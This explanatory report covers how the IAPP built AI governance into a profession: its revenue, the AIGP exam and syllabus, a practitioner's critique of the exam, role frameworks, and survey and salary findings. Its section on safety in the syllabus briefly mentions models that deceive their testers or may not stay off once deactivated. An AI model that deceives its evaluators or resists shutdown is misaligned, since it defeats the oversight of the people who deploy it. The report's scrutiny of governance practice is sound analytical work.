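# The IAPP and the Making of the AI Governance Profession

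## How a privacy association moved into AI governance

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) is a membership and certification body for people who look after personal data inside companies and public agencies. Founded in 2000 and based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, it dealt only with privacy for most of its history. Since May 2023 it has also tried to make "AI governance professional" a recognised occupation, with an exam, courses, conferences and job profiles. Many organisations now have to assign someone to decide which AI systems they may build, buy or use, and that person's training will affect which risks the organisation looks for.

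The phrase "AI governance" has two meanings. In public policy, it means the laws, treaties and institutions that governments use to steer the technology as a whole, especially the most capable models. Policymakers consider whether developers should need a licence, which tests should come before a release, and what to do if people lose control of a system. In companies and other organisations, it means controlling their own AI. LaLonde and Kanthasamy, in *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, written for the IAPP, define it as the "internal guidelines and practices" an organisation follows to develop, deploy or use AI responsibly. For example, a hospital practises this kind of governance when it lists its diagnostic software, gives each item an owner and refuses a product that performs badly on older patients. It can do this without taking a position on whether anyone should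 build superhuman AI. The IAPP trains people for this organisational work, and "AI governance" has that meaning from here on.

### A business built on certificates

The association has more than 90,000 members in 155 countries and has awarded 100,000 certifications, according to the IAPP's *About* page. It is a non-profit, but US tax law classes it as a business league rather than a charity. Business leagues work to improve conditions in a line of business, and donors cannot deduct gifts to the IAPP. ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*, a public record of its tax filings, shows that revenue rose from $12.0 million in 2013 to $71.3 million in 2024. Programme services brought in 89% of the 2024 total, and contributions brought in nothing.

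The IAPP's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 lists training and certification, events, and publications and research as its "programme services", meaning what it provides to people who do the job or want to. The form does not require a business league to report revenue for each service, and the IAPP did not, so outsiders cannot tell how much any one of them earns. But it is clear enough that the IAPP prospers when the occupation it serves grows.

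The IAPP's older credentials are the Certified Information Privacy Professional, which covers privacy law, the Certified Information Privacy Manager, which covers running a privacy programme, and the Certified Information Privacy Technologist, which covers privacy in information technology. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It carried large fines for violations and obliged many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, a post that few companies had ever defined. Hiring managers with no privacy expertise could ask for a certificate in the job advertisement, and lawyers and IT auditors could use one to move into privacy.

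Grant Thornton's *IAPP background summary*, from about 2020, reported that membership had grown 45% a year for two years running, credited the GDPR for much of that growth, and counted more than 21,000 holders of the three certificates. Programme revenue rose from $14.5 million in 2016 to $49.1 million in 2019, according to figures collected by ProPublica. An IAPP recruitment flyer advertised that certified privacy staff typically earned $17,000 more than uncertified peers. That comparison doesn't show that certification raised pay, because people who sit the exam may already hold better jobs. The growth figures also don't separate the IAPP's influence from the GDPR's. The timing suggests that the GDPR created most of the demand and that the IAPP organised it by giving the work a title and a syllabus.

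### The call to action

The IAPP had a chance to do the same again with AI, this time before the law was in place. On 10 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, the IAPP (2023) announced its AI Governance Center, a unit for AI education, networking and certification, and called it "a call to action for the privacy profession". J. Trevor Hughes, the association's president and chief executive, argued that privacy staff could apply their experience to AI and that the world needed these skills "at scale, and quickly".

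In InformationWeek's *Can Privacy Professionals Bring Governance to AI Before Regulators?*, an interview from the same month, Hughes pointed out that no country had a comprehensive AI law. Think tanks, universities and advocacy groups were studying AI, he said, but no organisation was training people "to actually do the work inside organizations". The harms he had in mind were discriminatory decisions, leaks of corporate information, copyright disputes, deepfakes and a wider loss of trust in news. He was reluctant to call AI an existential threat.

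The Center began with an advisory board of seventeen people. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Google Join AI Advisory Board to Prep Oversight Teams* (2023) led with Julie Brill and Keith Enright, the chief privacy officers of Microsoft and Google, whose companies had just released the Bing and Bard chatbots. The board also included privacy chiefs from IBM, eBay and the sports retailer Fanatics, three law-firm partners, three professors, and officials from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

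Many of these advisers already had ties to the association. The IAPP's 2023 tax filing, which ProPublica reproduces, lists five of the seventeen as directors, including Brill, and Enright was a director for several years until 2017. The presence of Microsoft and Google is therefore weaker evidence of industry-wide endorsement than the headlines implied. It shows that senior privacy officers who already helped run the IAPP wanted their own departments to take on AI.

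On 12 October 2023 the IAPP (2023) appointed Ashley Casovan as the first managing director. As director of data and digital for the Canadian government, she had led work on what the association describes as the first national policy for responsible AI. She then ran the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit whose president, Seth Dobrin, was already on the advisory board. Her job was to speak for the IAPP on AI governance and to deal with regulators, policymakers and industry.

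### The founding supporters and their interests

Ten days earlier, the IAPP's *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (2023) had listed 45 "foundational supporters". Together they had promised to train more than 1,000 employees, a little over twenty each on average. The IAPP launched its online AI governance course the same day, so the pledge also gave the course its first large group of customers.

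Some of the 45, such as Air New Zealand, Pfizer, Walgreens and the food company Cargill, used AI and needed staff who could manage it. Others had something to sell. At least sixteen were advisers or software vendors: seven law firms, including Baker McKenzie and DLA Piper; at least six accounting, consulting or privacy-advice firms; and Credo AI, Enzai and Transcend, which sell software for governing AI or data. The staffing company Allegis Group could expect to place the new professionals in jobs. Google, Microsoft and IBM sell AI to corporate customers, and presumably find it easier to sell to companies with a working approval process than to those whose lawyers reject every request.

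The software firms promoted their own AI governance work when they announced their support. Transcend signed up in July 2023 as the first supporter in the top tier, and its *IAPP AI Governance Supporter* (2023) promoted the AI governance roadmap it had released that month. OneTrust, a larger seller of privacy and compliance software, was not among the 45. It joined on 2 November, the last day for signing up, and timed its announcement to the IAPP's first AI governance conference in Boston. The same press release (OneTrust 2023) advertised a product that keeps an inventory of a company's AI systems and provides ready-made templates for assessing them against new laws and frameworks. OneTrust named Vodafone as a customer. Vodafone was also a founding supporter of the Center, and its global privacy officer, Mikko Niva, had chaired the IAPP's board at the launch.

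A company with no AI governance staff has nobody to fill in the software's inventory or argue for its licence fee, so each person the IAPP trains is a possible buyer. That commercial interest is a reason to check where the evidence of need came from, though it is ordinary and doesn't prove that the need was invented. Much of the evidence came from the IAPP. When Hughes announced the supporters, he cited IAPP research in which 60% of organisations had an AI governance function or would probably set one up within a year, while only 20% had a designated professional. The 60% figure also appears in the survey that LaLonde and Kanthasamy report, which drew just over 500 responses from IAPP members. Privacy staff are well placed to know what their employers are planning, but they also stood to gain from a new field that valued their skills.

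The ties have lasted. The IAPP's *AI governance* page now lists lawyers from the AI developers OpenAI and Cohere on the Center's advisory board, along with Navrina Singh, the head of Credo AI. In February 2026 the IAPP (2026) announced that Barbara Cosgrove of Workday, another founding supporter, would chair its board of directors and that Jessica Lee, head of privacy legal at OpenAI, would join the board. Brill left at the same time.

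### Why privacy staff were the obvious recruits

Companies seem to have given AI governance work to privacy departments because those departments already had the routines for it. Commercial interest does not explain that choice. The GDPR requires an organisation to keep records of what personal data it processes and why, bind its vendors by contract, and carry out an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. An impact assessment is a documented review of whom a system could harm, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and what the organisation will do about it.

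Each routine has a close counterpart in AI governance. The record of data processing becomes an inventory of AI systems. The vendor review also covers how the supplier trained and tested its model. Bloomberg Law described how an impact assessment could expand from what a product does with personal data to what an AI system does to its users or to society, such as discrimination in lending.

Lending also shows the limits of the resemblance. A privacy officer looking at a loan-scoring system can establish what data it uses, on what legal basis, who receives the data and how long the lender keeps it. But somebody has to run the model on test cases and compare error rates to find out whether it turns down creditworthy applicants from one group more often than another. Many privacy lawyers have never done that kind of statistical work.

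Companies acted on this resemblance. In a 2023 survey by the IAPP and the advisory firm FTI Consulting, more than half of the respondents who were designing an approach to AI governance were building it on top of a privacy programme, and more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. The IAPP quoted both figures at the launch of the Center. They are good evidence that privacy programmes often took on AI governance work, but they don't show whether a privacy assessment catches the faults of an AI system.

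Privacy departments took up AI governance quickly. LaLonde and Kanthasamy found that it rose from ninth to second among the departments' strategic priorities between 2022 and 2023. A third of respondents named the lack of professional training and certification as a key obstacle, and 31% named a complete lack of qualified people.

### The rules that create the demand

One law created most of the new privacy jobs in 2018. Demand for AI governance comes from a looser mix of voluntary frameworks and a European law that has yet to take full effect.

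The US standards institute NIST issued its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out where and how a system will be used and whom it affects), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). IEC (2023) and its sister body ISO published an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and review cycles by which an organisation runs its AI. ISO intends it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Unlike the NIST framework, it is certifiable, as BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2023) points out. An outside auditor can check an organisation against the standard and issue a certificate, which covers how the organisation works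 but does not guarantee that any particular model is accurate or safe.

The EU AI Act is binding and entered into force in August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page explains with examples. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and these carry strict duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties, and the Act does not regulate those at the lowest level, which are the great majority. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under a separate chapter, with rules that depend on their capabilities. The Act places duties on both the developer that builds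 a system (the "provider" in the Act) and the deployer that uses it, so it also applies to an ordinary employer that buys recruitment software.

Two parts of the Act mattered most to anyone selling training, and in July 2026 the EU weakened one and postponed the other. Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to developers and deployers at every level of risk. From February 2025 it required them to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, they need only "take measures to support" that understanding, and they do not have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, calls this a softened form of the duty. A short internal course may now be enough for most employees, so professional certification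 must compete on its usefulness to the people who run the programme.

The amending regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers gave two main reasons: the technical standards that companies were meant to follow were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. By October 2026 only one of those standards had appeared, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. An employer that screens applicants with AI in the EU thus has sixteen months longer to prepare than the Act first allowed, and can wait longer to hire someone to do that work.

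## What the AIGP certification teaches and tests

The IAPP's certificate for the people who run these programmes is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). The IAPP (2024) opened the exam in March 2024, five months after it began selling the course. The IAPP (2024) sets no prerequisites in its candidate handbook, so a graduate with no work experience can book the same exam as a lawyer with twenty years in data protection.

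### From registration to renewal

The exam costs $649 for IAPP members and $799 for everyone else, according to the IAPP's *AIGP Exam* page. Candidates can buy it alone and study from the free syllabus, or they can add paid preparation materials. The IAPP's *AI Governance Professional (AIGP) Online Training* consists of eight video modules that replace 13 hours of live teaching, and costs $995 for members and $1,195 for non-members. The *AIGP Practice Exam Digital* adds $50 or $60, and the textbook $85 or $95. A non-member who buys all four pays $2,149. A member pays $1,779, plus $295 a year for membership.

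The training team built the first course in 17 weeks, a process that usually takes the IAPP about a year. The team brought experts to the association's headquarters and filmed them. It didn't print a textbook because the field was changing too fast. The book, *AI Governance: From Strategy to Execution*, came out three years later, at the IAPP's Seattle conference in October 2026. The IAPP lists Kevin Fumai as lead author of the 388-page book, alongside more than forty chapter authors, including Ashley Casovan. The IAPP also offers a live two-day course. Its *AI Governance Professional* course in Washington in April 2026 had four trainers: two law-firm partners, an independent adviser and someone who ran AI governance at the drug company AstraZeneca.

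None of this guarantees a pass. The IAPP has separate groups of experts write the course and the exam to keep the exam impartial, so candidates may face questions on things the course never covered. The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study.

The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and three-quarter hours, or 99 seconds a question, plus a 15-minute break. Only 85 questions count towards the score, according to the IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* page; the other 15 are presumably being tried out for later exams. In 2024 about 30% of the questions were tied to case studies. Some questions now require several correct answers, with no partial credit. Candidates must submit the first half before the break and cannot go back to it.

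The pass mark is 300 on a scale from 100 to 500. A board of experts, helped by statistical analysis of trial results, decides how many correct answers show competence (IAPP, 2025). The IAPP then sets that number to 300 and a perfect paper to 500, so a score of 300 doesn't mean 60% of answers were correct. In a made-up example from the IAPP's general handbook, 50 correct answers out of 75 scored questions earn 300, and each further one adds eight points. Candidates who fail must wait seven days and pay for a retake, which in 2024 cost $475 for members and $625 for others.

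The certificate lasts two years. To renew it, holders must earn 20 continuing education credits and either remain IAPP members or pay $250. The 2026 study guide lists the 20 credits as an annual requirement, but the exam's store page and the 2024 handbook both set them for each two-year term. Under the 2024 rules, holders earned one credit for each hour at a relevant event and one for every 40 pages they read about AI, with reading capped at five credits. They could also earn up to seven credits for work such as auditing an AI system or drafting a policy, and up to twelve for writing exam questions. Holders have to retake the exam only if they let the certificate lapse for too long.

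The AIGP also lacks the outside accreditation that the IAPP's main privacy credentials have. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, a US body that inspects certification schemes, accredits four IAPP privacy credentials against an international standard. In September 2026 the IAPP's *Certification* page listed only those four as accredited. The IAPP says it runs the AIGP under the same policies, which may well be true, but the accreditor has not confirmed it.

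### Who writes the syllabus, and how it has changed

The syllabus, called the body of knowledge, lists what a candidate must know and be able to do. The IAPP promises that every exam question will fall under one of its topics. An "exam development board" of practitioners maintains it. For the first version, the IAPP also drew on the AI Governance Center's advisory board, and IBM staff commented on drafts, so an AI vendor helped decide what the people overseeing AI at its customers should learn. The syllabus still shows no obvious bias toward vendors, since it tells candidates to examine the vendor's contract for risks.

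eDiscovery Today's *AI Governance Professional Body of Knowledge Released by IAPP* (2023) dates version 1.0 to June of that year. It had six parts, which had grown to seven by the time of the exam. The IAPP's certification director, Doug Forman, expected to review it every six months. In practice the IAPP settled on annual reviews, as for its other exams.

The largest revision, version 2.0.1, took effect on 3 February 2025 and reduced the seven parts to four. According to the IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*, the board dropped the history of AI, material it judged too technical and not tied to governance, and laws not yet passed. It also removed the part called "Contemplating ongoing issues and concerns". In the IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025), the board explained that it wanted "practical responsibilities, not theoretical questions". The board added material on the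 differences between developers, deployers and users, and on carrying out or reviewing an impact assessment of a model the organisation has selected.

The board left out individual US state laws on AI because they were too fragmented to test, so the section on AI-specific law covered only the EU AI Act. Version 2.1, in force since 2 February 2026, expanded that section to include AI laws passed elsewhere. It also added "system" alongside "model" throughout. The distinction matters because a model that scores job applicants fairly can still be part of an unfair system, for example if a recruiter sets the cut-off too high for part-time staff.

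The IAPP gives at least 90 days' notice of a new version. To change the exam again in early February 2027, it would have had to announce the change by early November 2026, and it seems not to have done so.

### The four domains

The exam blueprint sets a minimum and maximum number of questions for each domain. The ranges below come from the 2025 document, and the IAPP's summary of the 2026 updates lists no changes to them.

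| Domain | Questions | Midpoint | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations of AI governance | 16–20 | 18 | 21% |
| Laws, standards and frameworks | 19–23 | 21 | 25% |
| Governing AI development | 21–25 | 23 | 27% |
| Governing AI deployment and use | 21–25 | 23 | 27% |

The midpoints add up to 85, the number of scored questions.

The foundations domain covers what AI is, what harm it can do, who in an organisation should be responsible for what, and which policies to write. The legal domain covers privacy law (4 to 6 questions), copyright, discrimination, consumer protection, product liability, AI-specific laws, and voluntary frameworks such as those from NIST and ISO. The development domain covers designing a model, choosing its training data, testing it and releasing it. The deployment domain covers deciding whether to use a system, checking it before launch and supervising it afterwards.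 Supervision after launch is the largest single topic in the exam, with 9 to 11 questions.

Law makes up about a quarter of the exam score, so a privacy lawyer can't pass on legal knowledge alone, though candidates also have to identify the relevant laws in the development and deployment domains.

The IAPP classifies AIGP exam questions using Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to set learning goals. It ranks six mental skills from lowest to highest: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Most questions test the first four. One sample question in the study guide requires only knowledge of a definition. It asks for the main purpose of an impact assessment, and the choices are return on investment, potential benefits and harms, computing power, and design components.

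The syllabus calls for a professional to "create and implement" policies, which is a skill of the highest level. A multiple-choice exam can show that candidates recognise a sound policy, but hardly that they could write one and get a sales department to follow it. The exam has no prerequisites and no practical task, so it can't test experience, although the 2024 handbook describes it as a test of "professional competence and experience".

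### Safety in the syllabus

The 2025 syllabus requires candidates to identify the types of harm that AI poses to individuals, groups, organisations and society. Its examples include bias, complexity and "misalignment with objectives". AI safety researchers use "misalignment" for systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The syllabus does not define the phrase, which in a company could equally describe a sales forecast that optimises the wrong target. Types of harm is one of four items that share 4 to 6 exam questions, so candidates can expect one question on it on average, and that question may well not cover misalignment.

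Other safety practices appear as tasks. Developers and deployers should both run periodic checks, such as audits, security tests and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Both should document incidents, and developers should identify their causes, such as a brittle model or data that has changed since training. Deployers should try to foresee unintended uses and have a policy and controls to "deactivate or localize" a model that performs badly or doesn't comply with the law. Candidates must also know the EU AI Act's separate requirements for general-purpose models.

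These habits are useful at any level of risk. A company that has practiced switching off a chatbot is better prepared for a more serious failure. But the 2025 text does not mention loss of human control or models that deceive their testers, and "deactivate" implies that a system will stay off once someone switches it off.

### A company buys a CV-screening tool

A hypothetical case shows how the deployment tasks fit together. A hotel group receives 40,000 job applications a year and wants to buy software that ranks CVs.

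The person in charge of AI governance begins with the use case, asking whether the tool will only rank applications or also reject people, and whether the recruiters are ready to overrule it. The type of model matters too. The vendor offers to tune the product on the group's past hires, and if the group has mostly hired men as chefs, the tuned version could learn to favor men.

The next step is the impact assessment. Applicants with career breaks, foreign qualifications or disabilities might lose interviews they deserved, and would probably never find out why. The governance lead records these risks and the planned remedies, and lists the applicable laws, including privacy and discrimination law and, in the EU, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

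The group then negotiates the contract. It wants to see the vendor's test results and to hear about updates before they go live. It also wants to know who pays if an applicant sues, and whether the vendor may train other products on the CVs.

Before launch, the group requires the tool to shortlist women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, and men at no less than 80% of the rate for women. In a pilot it shortlists 30% of men and 25% of women, a ratio of 83%. The group goes ahead, trains its recruiters, tells applicants about the software and checks the rates every month. In the fifth month the rate for women falls to 21% while the rate for men stays at 30%, a ratio of 70%. The governance lead records an incident and uses the shutdown plan, which states who may turn the tool off. Under the plan, recruiters go back to reading CVs by hand. The group learns that the vendor had updated the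 model.

The AIGP covers each of these steps, and a buyer who had never thought about them would learn a good deal from the syllabus. As with loan scoring, its weak point is statistics. The syllabus lets the professional "perform or review" an assessment, so an AIGP holder may need a data analyst to judge whether a five-point gap in a small pilot is more than chance.

### Gallaher's critique

The pilot in the hotel case found a gap between groups that was within the agreed limit. It resembles a practice question that Donna Gallaher uses to criticize the exam in her white paper, *A Practitioner's Perspective*. Gallaher is a cybersecurity executive who holds two of the IAPP's privacy certificates and failed the AIGP exam twice. She co-chairs the Atlanta chapter of the FAIR Institute, which published the paper and promotes a rival, quantitative method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk.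 She therefore has a grievance and a method to promote, but readers can check several of her points against the IAPP's own documents.

In the practice question, testers find that a model is biased against one demographic group, but within the limits the project had accepted. Gallaher saw two plausible answers, which were to extend the project while looking for the cause or to convene a committee to reassess the model and the limits. She is sure that nearly every real business would extend the project, but reports that the committee is the better answer on the exam. She calls such answers "utopian", arguing that delay costs money and that staff who lose patience with committees will start using AI without asking anyone.

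She is right that a limit is of little use if managers reopen it whenever a result comes close. But extending the tool before anyone knows the cause exposes more people to the bias. The hotel group could keep its pilot at the current size while an analyst investigates, and neither of her answers allows for that.

She objects more broadly to how the exam treats risk. She attributes its approach to ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, and criticizes rating risks as high, medium or low. The 2025 syllabus does not list ISO 31000, but it gives a "probability/severity harms matrix", a grid that plots likelihood against severity, as an example of a way to manage risk.

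Such a grid can hide large differences between risks. Suppose a company defines "medium" likelihood as a 10% to 50% chance in a year, and "high" severity as any loss above $1 million. A scheduling tool has a 12% chance of failing in the busy season, at a cost of $1.2 million. An insurance-pricing model has a 45% chance of setting premiums too low, at a cost of $30 million. Both risks land in the same square. Gallaher's method multiplies how often a loss occurs by how large it is. A manager who can afford to fix only one problem can then compare an expected loss of $144,000 a year for the scheduling tool with $13.5 million for the pricing model.

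But companies often don't have them. After three months with a new CV-screening tool, the hotel group might put the yearly chance of a discrimination claim anywhere from 1% to 20%, and the cost anywhere from $50,000 to $5 million. The expected yearly loss would be between $500 and $1 million. A rating of "medium" is vague, but it takes ten minutes, and lawyers, engineers and recruiters can argue about it without a model. That matters a lot when there are two hundred systems to sort. A defender of Gallaher's method can reply that the wide range at least shows how little the company knows, whereas "medium" hides it. A company can also easily combine the two methods by using the grid to find its ten worst risks and then estimating losses for those. Gallaher herself proposes that the IAPP introduce quantitative ideas gradually, in questions that use both approaches.

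Gallaher's own hiring example shows a deeper problem with her formula, which counts only the company's money. She supposes that a screening tool is biased, that rejected applicants are unlikely to discover it, and that they could not sue if they did. The company's expected loss is then small, and she suggests that it might go ahead while paying for monitoring and fixes. The formula therefore gives a lower risk when discrimination is better hidden, although she insists that both methods recognise the harm to individuals. An analyst could add a price for each unfair rejection, but choosing that price takes the same kind of subjective judgement that Gallaher wants to remove. A grid can rate the harm to applicants directly, so the exam's caution seems right here.

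Gallaher also believes that the exam favours lawyers over engineers like her. The suspicion has some basis, since the IAPP's general handbook describes its exam boards as made up of "privacy professionals". But one candidate's two failures can't establish it, and she doesn't provide pass rates by profession, which could.

Her complaint about feedback is easier to confirm. In the shorter *Why I Failed the AIGP Exam*, she calls the marking a "black box". Candidates receive a total score and a percentage for each section, but not which answers were wrong or why. They can appeal against subjective decisions by the IAPP, such as the loss of a certificate, but the handbook does not offer a review of disputed questions. The IAPP has a practical reason for secrecy, because it reuses questions and typically replaces only 10% to 15% of each exam form a year, so published answers would soon help people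 cheat. It could still publish the questions it retires and explain the answers.

The IAPP seems not to have replied to Gallaher in public. She says that when she raised her concerns privately, she was told, in effect, to pay for another attempt. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right about the questions, because every candidate signs an agreement not to discuss them without the IAPP's written approval.

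## Who does AI governance work and how the IAPP defines the job

Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, published on 30 September 2026, contains the IAPP's description of AI governance jobs. It came out two and a half years after the IAPP opened the AIGP exam. Certification bodies usually work out what people in a job do before they write the test. Practitioners drafted the AIGP syllabus, so the exam had a basis in practice, but the IAPP had yet to establish who does this work and under what job titles.

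### Eight types of work

For the framework, Casovan used the IAPP's surveys from 2023 to 2026 and outside research on AI assurance, meaning the testing, auditing and certification that show others whether an AI system meets stated criteria. Between January and July 2026, the IAPP also collected public job profiles, from several regions and industries, that explicitly called for AI governance work. It sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. It then described the roles using a template from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The first part of the framework covers executive functions, the leaders who are accountable for AI governance. The second covers professional profiles, the roles that support them.

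Casovan's main finding is that no single person or role does AI governance work. At the hotel group that bought a CV-screening tool, for example, a lawyer negotiates the contract, an analyst compares shortlisting rates, and a recruitment manager decides whether to switch the tool off. Somebody outside the project should check their work, and none of these people needs "AI governance" in their job title.

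This finding is fairly convincing because a search for profiles that mention AI governance should favour dedicated posts, yet it still found work in many departments. The search would also have missed a data scientist whose advert asked for "fairness testing". Casovan's account of the method doesn't give the number of profiles or the share in each type, so readers can't tell whether legal work makes up half of the total or a tenth.

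The finding is hard to reconcile with the IAPP's earlier ambitions. The IAPP's *The time to professionalize AI governance is now* cited law and medicine as models of mature professions with their own codes of conduct. Members of each profession also share a long training and need a licence, and the law bars other people from much of their work. Nobody needs a licence to govern a company's AI, and many of the people who do it already belong to another profession, such as company lawyers who review AI contracts.

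SFIA, the Skills Framework for the Information Age, is a general catalogue of digital skills that employers use to write job descriptions. Its guidance also treats AI governance as a set of responsibilities spread across engineering, operations and independent oversight. SFIA further argues that employers don't need a separate AI classification because governance, risk management, quality assurance, compliance and ethics are already "established professional skills". SFIA wants employers to use its own catalogue, but the argument is reasonable, since a good risk manager can apply existing skills to the risks of an AI model.

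Casovan would reply that scattered work needs a common vocabulary more than concentrated work does. She warns that product, legal, engineering and policy teams duplicate or contradict each other's work when nobody has defined their roles. Cybersecurity is an example in her favour, because employers treat it as one field even though ENISA's framework has twelve profiles, from penetration tester to chief information security officer. On this evidence, there is room for a coordinator in larger organisations and some shared training for everyone else, but much less support for a single profession with one route in.

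The common vocabulary also has competitors, and an employer writing a job advert now has three classifications to choose from. Casovan hopes to map the IAPP's profiles to the EU's e-Competence Framework, a standard list of IT skills, but thinks the market must mature first. CEN-CENELEC (2026), the European standards bodies, had already mapped role profiles for AI jobs in general to that framework in a March 2026 draft. The SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles* then matched those profiles to SFIA's own skills.

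### What the 2025 report found

*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Jones, Casovan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of how companies staff this work. It draws mainly on the IAPP's annual governance survey from spring 2024, which more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories answered. About 65% worked for organisations based in North America and 24% for those based in Europe. Seven companies also supplied case studies: Mastercard, TELUS, Boston Consulting Group, Kroll, IBM, Randstad and Cohere. The IAPP produced the report with Credo AI, the software vendor that was among its founding supporters. The survey answers were about a year old when the report came out in April 2025.

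Of the organisations surveyed, 77% were working on AI governance. The share was close to 90% among those already using AI, and 30% among those not yet using it. But only 8% of all the organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional, and the share was only 10% among those already working on AI governance.

That is hard to reconcile with the finding that only 10 of 671 respondents expected to need no additional staff in the next year. Most likely, companies planned to give the work to people they already employed. The question also seems to have been ambiguous. Sentinella and colleagues report that organisations expected to "task" an average of 9.8 people with AI governance, which could mean everyone assigned to it, but elsewhere they treat the same answers as additional staff. A training company could cite the second reading as evidence of a hiring boom, but the 8% figure would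 not support that claim.

Two of the headline numbers don't match the charts. According to the summary, 50% of AI governance professionals work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. But the chart counts organisations, grouped by which department has primary responsibility. Privacy led in 22%, legal and compliance in 22%, and ethics and compliance in 6%, which add up to the 50%. IT led in 17% and data governance in 10%.

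The summary also reports that 23.5% of respondents struggle to find qualified AI professionals, but the chart of obstacles gives the figure as 31%. The 31% is safer to use because the chart shows it beside all the other obstacles, while the summary doesn't explain where 23.5% came from. Neither figure measures a shortage of governance staff specifically, since "AI professionals" could include engineers.

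The same chart gives less support to the IAPP's case for its certificate. Only 13% named a lack of professional training or certification as an obstacle, down from a third in the 2023 survey, and it ranked nineteenth of 21. The arrival of the AIGP may explain part of the fall, though a change in the list of answers could also have caused it. The two most common obstacles, at 49% each, were a poor understanding of AI and of the organisation's obligations. A good course would help with both, so respondents may want what the IAPP teaches without feeling that they need a certificate.

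Money was a more common complaint, with 64% calling their AI governance budget insufficient and 18% calling it sufficient. Organisations that spent more than $5 million were the only group in which a majority, 62%, thought they had enough.

The companies in the case studies arrange the work very differently. Mastercard merged its privacy and data strategy efforts into one programme in 2022, with lawyers, policy experts and data scientists on the team. Randstad, a recruitment company, has no separate AI governance function and relies on a working group and a steering committee. Cohere, which builds AI models, gives the job to a "Responsible Machine Learning" team that includes specialists in model safety. Boston Consulting Group compared the commercial software for managing AI risk, found nothing that met its needs and built its own. The report was produced with a vendor of such software.

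### What a survey of members can show

The IAPP mostly surveys its own members. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) describes a survey of 74 questions that the IAPP sent to its global membership between April and June 2025. More than 600 people in 45 countries and territories replied. A company that has no privacy office and whose engineers govern its AI may have no IAPP member to respond, so the surveys probably overstate how often privacy departments are in charge of AI governance. They may also overstate how many organisations are working on AI governance at all, since members who do that work have more reason to respond.

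The surveys are better evidence about organisations that already employ privacy staff. The IAPP (2023) found that 57% of privacy functions had taken on AI governance, and Sentinella and colleagues reported 59% a year later. Both results suggest that the work of these departments has changed. Results that go against the IAPP's commercial interest, such as the 8% recruiting and the 13% missing a certificate, are also more credible than results that help it sell courses.

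In the 2025 report, 67% of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the EU AI Act where the privacy department led AI governance, compared with 36% where IT led. Sentinella and colleagues infer that privacy departments are better suited to lead the work. That inference needs care, because many of those respondents were presumably rating their own department, and nobody checked whether the confident organisations complied.

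Some privacy staff are less sure that AI governance belongs to them. In *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, an opinion piece for the IAPP, Troester-Falk observes that organisations often ask privacy staff to help lead this work before deciding which part is theirs. She recommends sorting the tasks into those to keep, learn, redirect and buy in.

The newest IAPP figures suggest that money is still short. For *Digital Risk Report 2026*, LaLonde and Jones (2026) asked nearly 600 people in privacy, AI governance and related fields to choose their top three risks from a list of 23, and 77% chose at least one internal organisational risk. Insufficient budgets and outdated processes were prominent. LaLonde and Jones add that organisations are giving governance and compliance a lower priority, probably in part because they fear falling behind. The figures don't show whether the share of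 people short of money has risen or fallen from 64% in 2024, because the question was different and covered more than AI.

A survey by the recruitment firm Barclay Simpson (2026) offers a partial check from outside the IAPP. It found that 56% of employers of privacy and AI governance staff said shortages were hurting performance, even though hiring was subdued. The firm earns fees by filling such posts, so it has an incentive to find a shortage. Still, this pattern of plenty of work but few vacancies resembles the IAPP's results.

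### Pay and the number of people trained

The IAPP added AI governance staff to its salary survey in spring 2025, and more than 1,600 people from over 60 countries replied. According to the IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025), median pay was $123,000 for people who worked only in privacy, $151,800 for those who worked only in AI governance, and $169,700 for those who did both. In the technology sector, median pay was $221,000 for technical AI governance roles and $205,000 for legal and compliance roles. These are still the IAPP's current pay data, and LaLonde used the same survey in *Privacy Salary Benchmark* in November 2026.

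The IAPP states on its infographic of the results that AIGP holders earn 26% more than people with no certifications. The comparison group is small, since at least 77% of respondents held an IAPP certificate, leaving at most 23%, or about 370 people, with none. The difference may also partly reflect where people live, since the median base salary was $190,000 in North America and $112,000 in Europe.

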